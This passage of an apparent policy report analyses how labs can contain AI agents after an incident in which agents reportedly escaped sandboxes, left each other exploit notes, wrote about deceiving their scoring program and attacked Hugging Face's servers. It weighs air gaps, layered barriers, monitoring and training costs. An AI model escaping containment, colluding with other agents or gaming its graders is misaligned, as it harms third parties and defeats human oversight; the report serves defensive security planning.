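Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle." She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that a lab can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later, and if they are still as motivated to cheat as OpenAI's agents were, they will keep looking for holes. She thinks labs, researchers and governments need to work out how to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards for everyone.

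Recent experience supports part of her argument. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped in July. During the August pause, it hardened its research environments and staged attacks on them, but a model still reached the internet in September. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

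Cotra's argument is weaker against a strict air gap. A more capable agent is better at finding flaws in a filter, but it can't send a request over a connection that doesn't exist. It would have to persuade a person to help, or hide something in the files that people carry out. These risks also grow with capability, but an agent gets far fewer chances to try either method than to attack software.

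Imperfect barriers are also useful if they slow agents down. OpenAI's agents made their first known attempt to reach the internet through the mirror on 8 May and succeeded 18 days later. After OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in July, agents got through in less than two days. The shorter time seems to support Cotra, but the July agents included a model that had trained while the first route was open and so had a chance to practise.

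Agents also produce detectable activity when they try to get past a barrier. The scanning in June, the overloaded mirror in early July and the unusual use of credentials on 19 July each set off an alert at OpenAI. If each barrier takes agents a day to cross and monitors have a 50 percent chance of catching them each day, one barrier gives the lab a 50 percent chance of catching them in time, and three give it an 87.5 percent chance.

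This works only if someone acts on the alert. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, two weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The barriers had delayed the agents long enough for OpenAI to prevent the attack.

### Layers that fail together

OpenAI now argues that no single control should count as fully reliable, and that each security goal needs several independent ones. If each layer of isolation has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the layers fail independently, the chance that both of two layers will fail that year is 1 percent. With three layers, the chance that all will fail is 0.1 percent.

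Now suppose the layers share a weakness, such as a password that controls all of them, and that there is a 5 percent chance each year that agents exploit it. Each layer still has a 10 percent chance of failing overall, but half of that chance now comes from the shared weakness. The chance that all the layers fail is:

shared chance + (1 − shared chance) × (separate chance)ⁿ

where n is the number of layers and the separate chance, about 5.3 percent, is the chance that a layer fails on its own in a year when nobody exploits the shared weakness.

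| Layers | All fail if independent | All fail with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding a third layer makes almost no difference in the last column. If an escape costs a lab $100 million, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI's pauses, the third layer is worth about $250,000 a year. Removing the shared weakness from a two-layer system would be worth about $4.3 million a year if it left each layer with a 10 percent chance of failing. A lab should therefore look for weaknesses its layers share before it buys another layer.

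Layers can fail together for many reasons besides a shared password. Two filters on one machine both fail if an agent takes over that machine. Two teams can copy the same mistake from one template. OpenAI's new design puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, with further measures to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. But one very capable agent might still find flaws in both sets, so the risk of both failing is probably higher than the product of their failure rates.

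Communication between agents makes this problem much worse. Suppose a lab runs 8,980 attempts at hacking tasks, ten at each ExploitGym task, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a given barrier. If every agent has to start from scratch, the chance that any of them breaks two barriers is about 0.009 percent. If the first agent to break a barrier can leave the solution for the others, they can all work on the second. The chance that the agents break both barriers is then about 23 percent, roughly 2,500 times as high.

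The failure rates in both examples are invented, and real agents don't attack at random. Still, the second example suggests that stopping agents from sharing discoveries may protect more than adding a barrier. It should also be fairly cheap, since a second package mirror costs far less than a sealed data centre.

### What else the money could buy

Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Isolation mainly limits the damage, while training and instructions mainly reduce the chance that an agent tries to cause any. Monitoring reduces both somewhat if it leads someone to stop the agent early.

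Monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI is right that its newer system would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand. The system can also catch behavior that isolation doesn't prevent, such as agents cheating inside the sandbox or leaving each other notes. But monitoring costs much more than isolation. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 percent overhead, the $5 million that might pay for blocking outbound traffic would cover monitoring for only $25 million of inference.

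OpenAI is judging its own product, and it already knew what the agents had done. For its wider review of past training, the company made its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. If the system it tested included those improvements, the result overstates how well monitoring would have worked in July. An alert would also have gone to an organisation that had just decided to let the agents continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm may matter as much as the better detection.

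Monitors may also become less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Developers typically monitor a model by having another model check its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote very openly in that text about trying to deceive the program that scored them. A later model might not be so open, but a blocked connection works regardless of what the model writes.

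Better instructions are a much cheaper option. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and supporting software that customers' agents get, instead of the brief, generic instructions used in research. OpenAI credits ChatGPT's set-up in one place and that of Codex, its programming agent, in another, so it is not clear exactly what it tested.

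Even if better instructions do cut attacks a hundredfold, labs would still need isolation. If agents would otherwise attack infrastructure in a tenth of 8,980 attempts, or 898 times, about nine attacks would remain, and one successful agent can help the rest. But staff can investigate nine attacks far more easily than 898, so better instructions would make both barriers and monitoring more effective. They cost almost nothing to add. A lab measuring a model's maximum ability might worry that the instructions would hide some of it, but the lab could test for that by running the same tasks with and without them.

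OpenAI could also have prevented many of the attempts by changing the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the attack OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Dropping all 198 would save computing power, but OpenAI would no longer see when a model first solved one. It could instead run them separately, under stricter isolation.

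Training models not to cheat would tackle the cause directly, as Cotra wants. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring programs that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken. So far, the results are not good enough for training to replace barriers. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation may exaggerate what the model would do in practice, but a lab that knew of this result would be unwise to rely on the model behaving well.

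Despite these limits, the cheap forms of isolation are worth buying first. A lab that has already blocked outbound traffic and separated its mirrors would probably benefit more from monitoring, or from staff with clear authority to stop a test, than from air-gapping all its training.

### Which agents need the strictest isolation?

A lab can isolate some workloads more strictly than others. Under the rules it set after July, OpenAI bars high-risk and untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, so they can use only stored web content. OpenAI can let other research workloads fetch live pages on a case-by-case basis, as AISI now does for its evaluations. Before it resumed its riskiest cyber tests, AISI also added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

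Hacking tests with the usual filters switched off belong in the strictest group, as do early versions of powerful models that have not finished their safety training. The amount of computing an agent may use also matters, because OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. A lab learns the most about what a model can do from tests with very high computing limits, but those tests also give the model more time to look for a way out.

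Sorting agents by the subject of their tasks would have failed in 2026. The first agent that tried to reach the internet through OpenAI's mirror was filling in a spreadsheet, and the agent that posted the first message on the board needed a file about proteins. Neither task would have looked dangerous to someone listing risky subjects. Both agents shared a service with agents in other groups, so their notes could spread. A lab should therefore sort agents mainly by what the model can do, and keep the groups from sharing services that agents can write to.

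Sorting saves a lot of money. The table below uses the earlier estimates for a sandbox cluster the size of DeepSeek's DSec, at on-demand prices. It assumes that a tenth of the sandboxes need microVMs and that 96 GPUs are enough for the most dangerous tests.

| Measure | Isolation by risk | Strictest isolation for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outbound traffic | $5 million | Not needed on a sealed site |
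| Extra servers for microVMs | $6.5 million | $64.5 million |
| Sealed site | $17 million for 96 GPUs | $176 million in idle time for 10,000 GPUs |
| Offline copies and imitation websites | $9.3 million | $9.3 million |
| First-year total | About $38 million | About $250 million |

Neither total includes the sealed site's building or staff, which would add much more to the second total. Isolation by risk costs about 15 percent as much and still keeps the most dangerous tests behind a strict air gap. If models that can hack were confined to a few tests, this would largely satisfy the scientists' open letter, which asks for air-gapping only for those models.

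As ordinary models get better at hacking, a lab may move more of its sandboxes into microVMs, and each additional tenth will add about $6.5 million a year. The sealed site is harder to expand, because GPUs there cannot easily do other work. A lab could limit the site's cost by reserving it for tests with the filters off and keeping routine training in offline sandboxes with a single guarded link to the model.
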